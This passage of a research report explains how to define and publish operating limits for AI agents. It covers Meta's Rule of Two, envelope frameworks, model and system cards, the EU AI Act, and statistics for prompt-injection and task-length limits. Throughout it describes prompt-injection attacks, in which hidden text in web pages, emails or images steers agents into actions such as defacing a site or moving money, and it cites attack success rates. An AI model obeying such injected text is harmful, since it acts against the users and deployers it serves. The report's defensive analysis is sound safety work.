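- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes the state of something or communicates externally.

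An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's example is an imaginary Email-Bot that reads mail from strangers, searches its owner's inbox and sends replies. The owner could restrict it to known senders or check each reply before it goes out. The rule is a joint limit because the autonomy it permits depends on the inputs and the task.

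The rule is too permissive in places. An agent that reads public web pages and can edit a company's website may have no access to private data, but a hidden instruction could still lead it to deface the site. Yet the rule's diagram labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). The rule also covers only a single session, so an agent could combine all three properties over two sessions by saving notes from a stranger's email and reading them the next day alongside private files. To prevent this, the notes would have to keep the email's grade.

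Joint limits make sense even when there is no attacker. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* compares two tools with the same autonomy, one that summarises internal paperwork and one that explains consent to people joining a trial. A mistake in the consent explanation could matter far more, so the review bases the strictness of controls on both autonomy and impact.

### Published definitions of an envelope

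Several published frameworks try to define the whole set of conditions formally. Khlaaf's, the most descriptive, replaces the roads and weather of a car's operational design domain with five categories suited to AI: the field of application, the people involved, the "vector" (the routes by which data and users reach the system), protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data and money. Assessors work through the combinations and ask what could go wrong in each. Including protected characteristics is useful because a system can be well within its limits on average and outside them for one group of users. But Khlaaf leaves open how likely each hazard is, so the framework, though thorough, sets no threshold.

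Tuan and Sanyal's Agent Operational Envelope is closer to something that a computer could check. It has five parts:

$$\mathcal{E} = \langle \Pi, \Sigma, \Phi, \Gamma, \Lambda \rangle$$

The example is an agent that looks for money laundering. Π is the set of permitted actions, such as flagging a transaction or filing a report, and it excludes approving loans. Σ is the subject matter, here money-laundering rules, identity checks and sanctions. Φ contains rules that must always hold, such as never telling a customer about a suspicious-activity report on them. Γ is the relevant regulation and Λ is the autonomy level. A run stays inside the envelope if, at every step, the agent takes an action from Π, works on a subject within Σ and breaks no rule in Φ or Γ.

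The condition omits the autonomy level Λ, so an agent that skipped a required approval could still pass unless another rule caught it. It also has no term for input sources. A forged document might lead the agent to file a report on an innocent customer, and every step could still be a permitted action on a permitted subject. Tuan and Sanyal include prompt injection among their test scenarios, but someone reading the envelope could not learn which sources the agent may use.

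Safety cases handle input limits better. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases and sorts the claims they make. Its example of a "constrained" claim is that a system is safe when authorised employees use it with text-only inputs from internal sources. An "envelope-constrained" claim also requires the system to halt, reduce what it does or hand over to a person if it leaves the envelope.

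Lee and colleagues separate limits set by a system's design, such as having no internet connection, from limits that depend on the model's tendency to refuse. A deployer should say which kind it relies on, since prompt injection works by getting round the model's refusals. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring in operation. Without monitoring, a deployer may not find out that its system is operating outside its envelope.

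Cuneo and colleagues separate what tests would support from what the deployer chooses to allow, which none of these three definitions does. They let an organisation authorise less than its technology could support. They require technical evidence, permission under law, contract and policy, and a named person's acceptance of the remaining risk, and they stress that none of the three implies the others. Their envelope lists permitted and prohibited actions, required approvals, accounts, data, tools, counterparties, a time limit, a budget and the conditions for withdrawing permission. In the bank example, each approval covers one payment with a fixed payee, amount and date. If any of these details changes, the customer has to approve the payment again.

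Liu and Liu (2026) reach a similar position for medicine in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. On their five-level scale, a system at A0 only provides information, and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it prepares an action that a clinician must authorise for that particular case. At A3 it acts within bounds without such authorisation, and at A4 it manages care adaptively. They assign a level to each pairing of a task and an action, so a hospital could run one system at A3 for appointment reminders and at A1 for prescriptions. They regard greater autonomy as optional, and a hospital may reasonably stay at A1 or A2.

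| Definition | Inputs | Autonomy | Tasks | Limit below what tests support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf | Yes, under "vector" | Only as human roles | By field | Not covered |
| Tuan and Sanyal | No separate part | Four levels | By action and subject | Not covered |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes, in the wording of claims | Through limits on capability | By stated use | Not covered |
| Cuneo and colleagues | By data, tools and counterparties | Five levels | By action | Allowed |
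| Liu and Liu | Within recorded operating conditions | Five levels | By task and action together | Allowed |

### A sample envelope

The following envelope is for a customer-service agent at an invented furniture shop. The figures are invented too, and the shop would have to derive its own from test results.

| Item | Published limit |
|---|---|
| System | Order Help 3.2, with the model version, prompts and tools listed in the shop's release record |
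| Valid | 4 January to 31 March 2027, or until the model, prompts or tools change, if sooner |
| May read | Messages typed by the signed-in customer, that customer's own orders, and help pages that only named staff can edit |
| May not read | Attachments, links, forwarded emails, product reviews or the web |
| May do alone | Answer questions about orders, delivery and returns, in plain text without links or images |
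| May do if a member of staff approves each case | Refund up to £50 to the original card, or change a delivery date |
| May not do | Change an address or payment details, or handle injuries, safety complaints or legal claims |
| Length and totals | 20 actions per conversation and £2,000 in refunds per day across all customers |
| Accepted failure rate | One wrong outcome per 1,000 conversations |
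| Test results | Passed: refunds up to £150 with staff approval; photos of damaged goods. Failed: refunds without approval. Not tested: phone calls; languages other than English |
| Outside these limits | The agent stops, tells the customer and passes the conversation to staff. Unfinished refunds stay on hold. When the shop is closed, the customer gets a reference number and a call the next working day |
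| Responsible | Head of customer service, who can switch the agent off and receives reports of breaches |

To handle a refund, the agent reads a stranger's message, sees private data and moves money, so Meta's rule requires a person to approve each refund. A strict reader of the rule could also require approval for answers to questions about orders, by counting the agent's reply as external communication. The shop could argue that the reply contains only the customer's own data, goes only to that customer and has no links or images that could carry the data elsewhere. Someone who had stolen the customer's password could read the orders through the agent, but they could also read them on the website.

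The shop has left out photos, although the agent passed its tests with them, because an image can contain hidden instructions. This will annoy customers reporting damage, such as a broken table leg, who are the most likely to want to send a photo. The shop has also set the refund limit at a third of the highest amount it tested. Derating a capacitor makes it fail less often, but lowering the refund limit may not have the same effect, because the agent may misjudge a £50 refund as often as a £150 one. The lower limit mainly makes each mistake cheaper and gives fraudsters less reason to try.

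## What do AI developers and deployers publish about limits today?

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card, which gave AI firms a standard place for much of what the furniture shop's envelope contains. A model card is a short document that accompanies a machine learning model and describes its purpose and performance. Developers list the main uses, the expected users and the out-of-scope uses under "intended use". One sample card covered a model that detects smiles in photographs. The model suited jobs such as finding the smiling pictures in an album, but the card ruled out using it to judge emotions, because the training labels recorded only how faces looked.

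Another section, on "factors", covers conditions that affect performance, such as the lighting, the camera or the group a person belongs to. A developer who filled in both sections thoroughly would have much of an operating envelope, though without a margin. A use may be listed as out of scope because the model failed at it, nobody tested it or the developer disapproves of it, and the format does not require developers to give the reason.

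### What developers fill in

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten published cards with 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines and three documentation frameworks, including the 2019 one. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models that were trending in early 2025 on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models. Almost all the cards stated intended uses, but fewer stated limitations or inappropriate uses. Some included specific warnings, such as against using the image generator FLUX.1 for fact-checking or OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper for autonomous decision-making.

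Descriptions of the factors that affect accuracy were scarce. This is probably the more serious gap for an envelope, because a deployer who does not know the factors cannot tell when an intended use has drifted into conditions that the model handles badly. Only one of the 26 guidelines asked developers to say how long they would keep a model safe and secure, so an expiry date like the furniture shop's is rare even as a recommendation.

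Ten cards is a small sample. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers treat cards mainly as marketing, which would explain the pattern, since limitations don't help sell a model the way intended uses do.

A larger survey, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found similar gaps when it examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.

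| What the developer provided | Models out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 |
| An explicit licence | 425 |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 |

The safety figure overstates what developers disclosed, because many safety sections contained only general disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content". These sections did not describe the tests, the failures developers had seen or the conditions in which safety gets worse, so a deployer could not use them to set a limit.

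The number of safety terms in a card depended mostly on who developed the model. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation, so developers do not seem to write fuller cards in response to user demand.

Even a published restriction may have little effect. About 61% of the models had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which leave little room for limits on use. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither their cards nor their licences mention it, so someone who downloads Qwen may never learn of it. Developers of open-weight models also often have no practical way to see how people use them.

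A model card also cannot cover what a deployer adds to the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine that cannot go anywhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. System cards are supposed to describe the whole system. OpenAI and Anthropic publish them with their major models, and Meta has published 22 to explain how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show people. Microsoft's "transparency notes" for its Copilot products cover safety boundaries, ways the products can fail and controls for deployment. Google relies more on model cards and guidance for developers.

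These documents have no common format, which makes products hard to compare. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a standard format that would include prohibited uses and the system's operational boundaries. Each known safety hazard would get an identifier, as software vulnerabilities already do, so that users could check whether the developer had fixed it. They also want more of the content to be machine-readable so that a deployer's software could compare a provider's limits with its own settings, which nobody can do reliably with 200 pages of prose.

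### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of agents. It describes 30 agents as of 31 December 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to be publicly available, general-purpose, able to act with little supervision, and usable without programming to set it up. Each also had to meet a criterion for importance, such as having a developer worth at least $1 billion or at least 10,000 web searches.

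Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in total, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations and ran no safety tests of their own. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

Eight of the Index's 45 fields cover safety, evaluation and social impact, which gives 240 entries across its 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%), compared with 17% of entries across the whole Index.

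| Type of agent | Number | Safety fields with no public information | Usual autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 4 to 5 |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) | 3 to 5 once deployed |

Feng and colleagues defined the levels, of which 5 is the most autonomous. Firms therefore tended to publish least about the most autonomous agents. Individual products varied even more. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had it in only one.

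Only four agents had a system card covering the agent itself as well as its model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code.) According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, so nine of those had no published safety evaluation of their behaviour as agents. Tests of the underlying model are a poor substitute, because an agent's tools, memory and planning also affect what it does. Of all 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, while nine had published scores on capability benchmarks.

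A firm that leaves a field blank may still have run tests and kept the results private or shared them only with customers. But users can't check a rating against results they haven't seen.

The Index also recorded controls that could form part of an operating limit. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four autonomous agents did not. Four browser agents asked for approval only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. Nine agents had documented sandboxing, which means running software in an isolated space where mistakes can do less damage.

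HubSpot, a business software company, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models. According to its product documentation, the agents need a person's approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a database changes, can run without it. HubSpot documents its security certifications and says that an outside firm tried to break into the product, but Staufer and colleagues found no account of the method or results. The default approval limits the agents' autonomy. A customer deciding whether to switch it off would want to know how often the agents go wrong without it.

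Staufer and colleagues add that HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use the agents, and customers cannot inspect the model, so neither can easily tell whether the other has left a margin.

Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, carries out a user's request without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent has for sensitive operations. Security researchers found in 2025 that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as commands, so it combined the least trustworthy inputs with the highest autonomy in the Index. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet as an agent.

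### The newest cards

The largest developers have published much more about agents since the Index's cutoff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers prompt injection separately for coding, computer use and web browsing. It consists mostly of test results, and no heading in its table of contents refers to intended uses or operating conditions.

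OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar structure, with sections on prompt injection, health, hallucinations and whether the model obeys restrictions. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the alignment section to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This is the difference between a tested limit and the edge of testing, but a deployer must still decide which settings to exclude because of it.

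In their summaries, both companies often compare a model with its predecessors. For instance, OpenAI says GPT‑6 Astra responds more safely than GPT‑5.6 Sol to challenging requests. Such comparisons may help a customer decide whether to upgrade, but a safer model can still be too unreliable for a particular job.

The statements in these documents fall into four groups, although the boundaries are not always clear.

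| Kind of statement | Example | What is missing for a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Mythos 5.1 gave more incorrect answers to factual questions than Mythos 5, and also more correct ones | A decision on which uses to permit |
| Advice | Safety instructions improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests on claude.ai, which suggests that deployers should add their own | An obligation to follow it |
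| Contractual prohibition | Anthropic's Usage Policy lists banned uses | A link to test results |
| Operating limit | Fable 5.1 blocks certain biology and cybersecurity tasks | A stated margin |

Contractual prohibitions mostly cover things people should not do with a model, however well it would perform. Anthropic's Usage Policy also sets requirements for high-risk uses, which are closer to an operating envelope. The version that took effect in September 2025 required a qualified professional to review advice in fields such as law and healthcare before it reached a consumer. This rule limits a model's autonomy according to the type of task, but the limit does not vary with the model's test results.

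The operating limits on Anthropic's top models also depend on who is using them. According to Anthropic's announcement of the latest versions, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. In effect, Anthropic gives one model two ratings, much as NAVSEA gives one chip different temperature limits for different environments.

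Anthropic also chose what it calls a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. With this margin, the classifiers also block some harmless and borderline requests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic plans to keep this margin while it works to reduce false alarms.

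This is the closest any of these documents comes to derating. Anthropic accepts some loss of usefulness in exchange for protection, and tells users so. But its summary does not give the size of the margin, and the company had found no critical-severity jailbreak in either model, so it had no measured failure of that kind to stay below. The margin also guards against people misusing the model, so it does not help a company whose accounts assistant might pay the wrong supplier.

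None of the limits described here is set at a stated distance below a measured failure point. Electronics buyers can derate from the manufacturer's rating, but AI deployers get test results and a list of prohibited uses, so they have to work out a rating themselves before they can derate from it.

### Margins in release decisions

Developers have been more willing to use margins when deciding how heavily to guard a model. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established that it had. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added protections, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice to cause severe harm.

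Anthropic currently has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities, and it "treats" Opus 5.5 as having them. It placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 while admitting some uncertainty, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. So Anthropic does not always move a model up a level when it is uncertain, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much doubt would lead it to do so.

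In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raised a related problem with the next model. He agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2 but asked what result would have met the threshold. In the passages he quotes from Anthropic's card, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one test, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. However, no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures show movement towards a threshold, but nobody can calculate the remaining margin without knowing what score would cross it.

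The thresholds change too. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the company's thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. A reader comparing two cards therefore has to check which version of the thresholds each one used, as well as the scores.

AI research is also where the lack of a margin is easiest to see. Anthropic reported in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. By Mowshowitz's account, the evaluator METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold. The two measurements may not be directly comparable, but an engineer would close a bridge with a limit of 2 if its load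 was estimated at 1.9 and could be as high as 3.

OpenAI likewise assesses models against levels of dangerous capability, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the tests for the "High" and "Critical" levels. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that both new models were at Critical for cybersecurity. These levels concern the most severe harms, so a model could fall below all of them and still misfile a tenth of a company's invoices.

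### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes fairly close to requiring an operating envelope, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and some safety components of regulated products. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use, which must cover:

- the intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, with any known circumstances that could affect them;
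- foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- specifications for the input data, where appropriate;
- the measures for human oversight.

Inputs, autonomy and tasks all fit in that list. Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions, monitor how it operates and assign competent people to oversee it. If a provider wrote a conservative limit into the instructions, deployers would be legally required to follow it.

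Neither Article 13 nor the Act's definition of intended purpose requires the limit to be conservative. The articles also do little to inform a deployer's customers. For most of the listed purposes, the provider must file its instructions in a public EU database, and the deployer must tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. But the deployer has no general duty to publish the limits it has chosen for its own use. The furniture shop's agent would probably not count as high-risk.

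The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A firm can find the date that applies to its system in the amended text.

Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. They must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. This information must include the intended tasks and the acceptable use policy, but the Act does not require providers to publish it.

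California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a report when they release a new model. The report must include the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use, and it can form part of a system card. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

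SB 53 lets the developer decide how detailed the conditions are and does not require a margin or a link to test results. A developer could probably comply by describing its model as a general-purpose assistant and pointing to a list of prohibited uses. The law's coverage depends on the computing power used in training, so it does not cover a bank or shop that builds an agent on someone else's model. That business chooses what the agent reads, which tools it has and who approves its actions, so it is usually better placed than the developer to state a specific limit.

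## How could a limit be calculated from test results?

A business that builds on someone else's model can work out a rating in three steps. It estimates how often the system might fail, allows for how many times people will use it, and then decides how much worse real use could be than the test. The last step is a judgement, and the arithmetic before it can make the final figure look more exact than it is.

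### From a clean test to a failure rate

A system that never fails in testing may still fail in use, because the test may have been too short to catch a rare failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean run would have been only 5% likely, and call it the 95% upper bound:

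$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For all but the smallest tests this is close to 3 divided by *n*. About 300 clean trials support a bound of 1%, and about 3,000 support a bound of 1 in 1,000. The furniture shop, which accepts one wrong outcome per 1,000 conversations, would therefore need about 3,000 test conversations without a mistake. If the agent makes *k* mistakes, the bound is the value of *p* that solves

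$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

A single mistake raises the shop's requirement to about 4,700 conversations, and two raise it to about 6,300.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a result of this kind. Anthropic tested the model on 129 browser scenarios containing prompt injections by professional testers. No attack succeeded with "auto mode" on. Auto mode is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards for browser use, and combines a filter on what the model reads with another on what it does. Putting 129 into the formula gives an upper bound of 2.3%.

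The bound depends on what counts as a trial. The attacker had ten attempts at each scenario, or 1,290 in all, and a deployer who counted each attempt as a trial would get a bound of 0.23%. That bound is too optimistic, because a system that resists the first attack in a scenario will probably resist the next nine as well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports a similar pattern in software tasks. When an AI attempted the same task several times, every attempt had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

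If the correlation between attempts is $\rho$, then *m* attempts at each of *s* scenarios are worth roughly this many independent trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{sm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, Anthropic's 1,290 attempts would count as about 235 independent trials, which gives a bound of 1.3%. Nobody outside the company knows the actual correlation, so counting scenarios is safer. The 2.3% bound then applies to the chance that an attacker with ten tries succeeds in a new scenario of the same kind. Anthropic also recorded no successful attacks with the model's extended thinking switched off, but a deployer can't combine the two runs into 258 trials, because both used the same scenarios.

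The result also applies to only one configuration. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios with extended thinking on, which gives an upper bound of about 14%. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, never runs without safeguards, but some customers use only the filter on incoming content. The test did not include that setup, so a company that leaves auto mode off cannot use the 2.3% figure and has no published figure to use instead.

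The older Claude Opus 4.8 failed in one of the same 129 scenarios with auto mode on, which gives a bound of 3.6%. A difference of one failure in a test this small doesn't show which of the two models is safer in that configuration.

### Repeated exposure

An assistant that reads outside content all year may meet many attacks. If each one succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

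$$P_N = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 63%. Anthropic therefore had good reason to call a 1% success rate "meaningful risk" when it reported a rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension.

The formula can badly overstate the danger from repeated attempts at the same target. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reported that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards. By the 200th attempt, at least one attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. The formula gives a higher figure than that after eight attempts, and nearly 100% after 200. With safeguards, the reported figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

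The formula overshoots because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of them are impossible to attack and that attempts on the other half succeed 20% of the time. The average is 10%, so the formula predicts an 88% chance of success within 20 attempts. In fact, the attacker nearly always succeeds in the vulnerable half and never in the other half, so the true figure is about 49%. In general, if $p_i$ is the rate in scenario *i* and $\bar p$ is the average,

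$$\text{average of } \left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^N$$

The two sides are equal only if every scenario is equally hard or there is just one attempt.

Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 show how large the gap can be. The table below gives those with extended thinking on. Each cell shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

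| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The safeguards in the browser row are auto mode. The other two rows use only the filter on incoming content.

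Without safeguards, Opus 5 had almost the same attack success rate per attempt in coding as in the graphical interface. The formula predicts that an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed about two-thirds of the time in either setting. In the tests, attackers succeeded in a third of the coding scenarios but in only one of the 14 with a graphical interface. A deployer who sees only the rate per attempt would miss this difference, so a rating should also give the share of scenarios in which attackers succeeded and the number of attempts.

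One in 14 is still weak evidence of safety, because with so few scenarios the 95% upper bound is about 30%. The 0.54% success rate over 2,800 attempts is therefore much less precise than it looks.

The formula with the average rate is about right when an assistant meets unrelated attacks in unrelated tasks, because each exposure is then more like a fresh draw from the whole mix. If one attacker keeps trying the same workflow, the measured share of scenarios is a better guide. A large company probably faces some of both. An attacker who learns from each failure may also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because *p* then rises over successive attempts.

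Opus 5 did well compared with its rivals at the time. Anthropic tested several companies' models on a benchmark that it built with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and others. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rivals may have had extra safeguards switched on, while the Claude models did not. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and a deployer needs the figures for the version it runs.

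The calculation can also run backwards, from an acceptable annual risk to the number of trials needed. Suppose a company expects 1,000 attacks a year and will accept a 5% chance that any of them succeeds. Each attack can then have at most about a 1 in 19,500 chance of success, and showing that would take about 58,000 independent clean trials. Few deployers could run so many. Lowering *N*, for example by blocking mail from unknown senders, or making a successful attack less harmful is usually easier.

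### Task length

For ordinary mistakes, the most developed way to relate difficulty to failure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given probability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours is expected to complete half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent typically works several times faster than the expert, so the horizon is not how long it can run alone.

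METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In Nguyen and Fithian's notation, slightly simplified, the probability *p* of completing a task of length *t* follows

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

Here *a* reflects the agent's ability, and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR publishes horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, which would be poor for most jobs. A deployer might want 99%.

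If the curve is right, the two published horizons are enough to calculate any other. Writing $t_q$ for the horizon at success rate *q*,

$$\frac{t_{0.5}}{t_q} = \left(\frac{t_{0.5}}{t_{0.8}}\right)^{\ln\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\ln 4}$$

Suppose that an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. For 99%, the exponent is about 3.315, and 5 raised to that power is about 207. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have these limits:

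| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds |

The limits in the bottom rows depend heavily on the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. If that ratio were a quarter instead of a fifth, the 99% limit would double to 6 minutes. If it were a tenth, the limit would fall to 17 seconds. Claude Opus 4.5 had a ratio of about a tenth, with a 50% horizon of about five hours and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The formula then gives a 99% horizon of about six seconds, and nobody should publish a figure that is so sensitive to the ratio.

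METR does not report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and time. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. If a bug in the test makes one task in 50 impossible, even a perfect agent scores only 98%.

The curve may also have the wrong shape at the short task lengths a cautious deployer might choose. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, though it rises fairly steadily elsewhere. A deployer who cuts the permitted length from 30 minutes to 3 may therefore gain much less reliability than the formula predicts.

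The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error alone could put the 3-minute limit anywhere from about 1 to 7 minutes. The rate at which horizons double was much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every variation, but a deployer needs the horizon itself to set a limit.

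Recent horizons are also hard to measure because the tasks are now too easy for the models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Dividing that interval by 207 gives a 99% horizon between 1.5 and 19 minutes, without allowing for the other problems. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks, and last added a model's results for it in May 2026.

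In November, METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving quickly where software could check the answer but were weaker where the work required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A time horizon measured on checkable tasks is therefore a poor basis for limiting an agent that gives advice or sets priorities.

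Task length may be the wrong thing to limit. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, around its 50% horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. A cap on length would exclude tasks that the agent reliably completes and admit some that it reliably fails. A deployer with a few recurring tasks would do better to test the agent on each one and list those it passes.

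Results from real work also vary by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's coding agents perform in its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A limit based on the 46% figure would be too strict for the checks and far too lenient for the inference code.

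### Stricter thresholds for more serious actions

One accepted failure rate for everything an agent does makes little sense if some of its mistakes cost pennies and others cost lives. Armesto and Kolb address this in *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) with what they call a delegation envelope, the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action is inside the envelope if the agent has understood the task correctly, relied on permitted evidence, followed a permitted method and had the authority to act. Since nobody can be certain of all this, Armesto and Kolb require only that it is probable enough, and they raise the required probability with the severity *R* of the action:

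$$D = \{a : \Pr[\text{all four conditions hold for } a] \ge \alpha(R(a))\}$$

The threshold α must not fall as severity increases. In one example, an agent that rebooks business travel may hold a fare without approval if the trip is domestic, the cabin is unchanged and the extra cost is at most $200. It needs approval to hold a fare for an international trip. Holding a fare is less serious than buying a ticket because the agent can release the hold.

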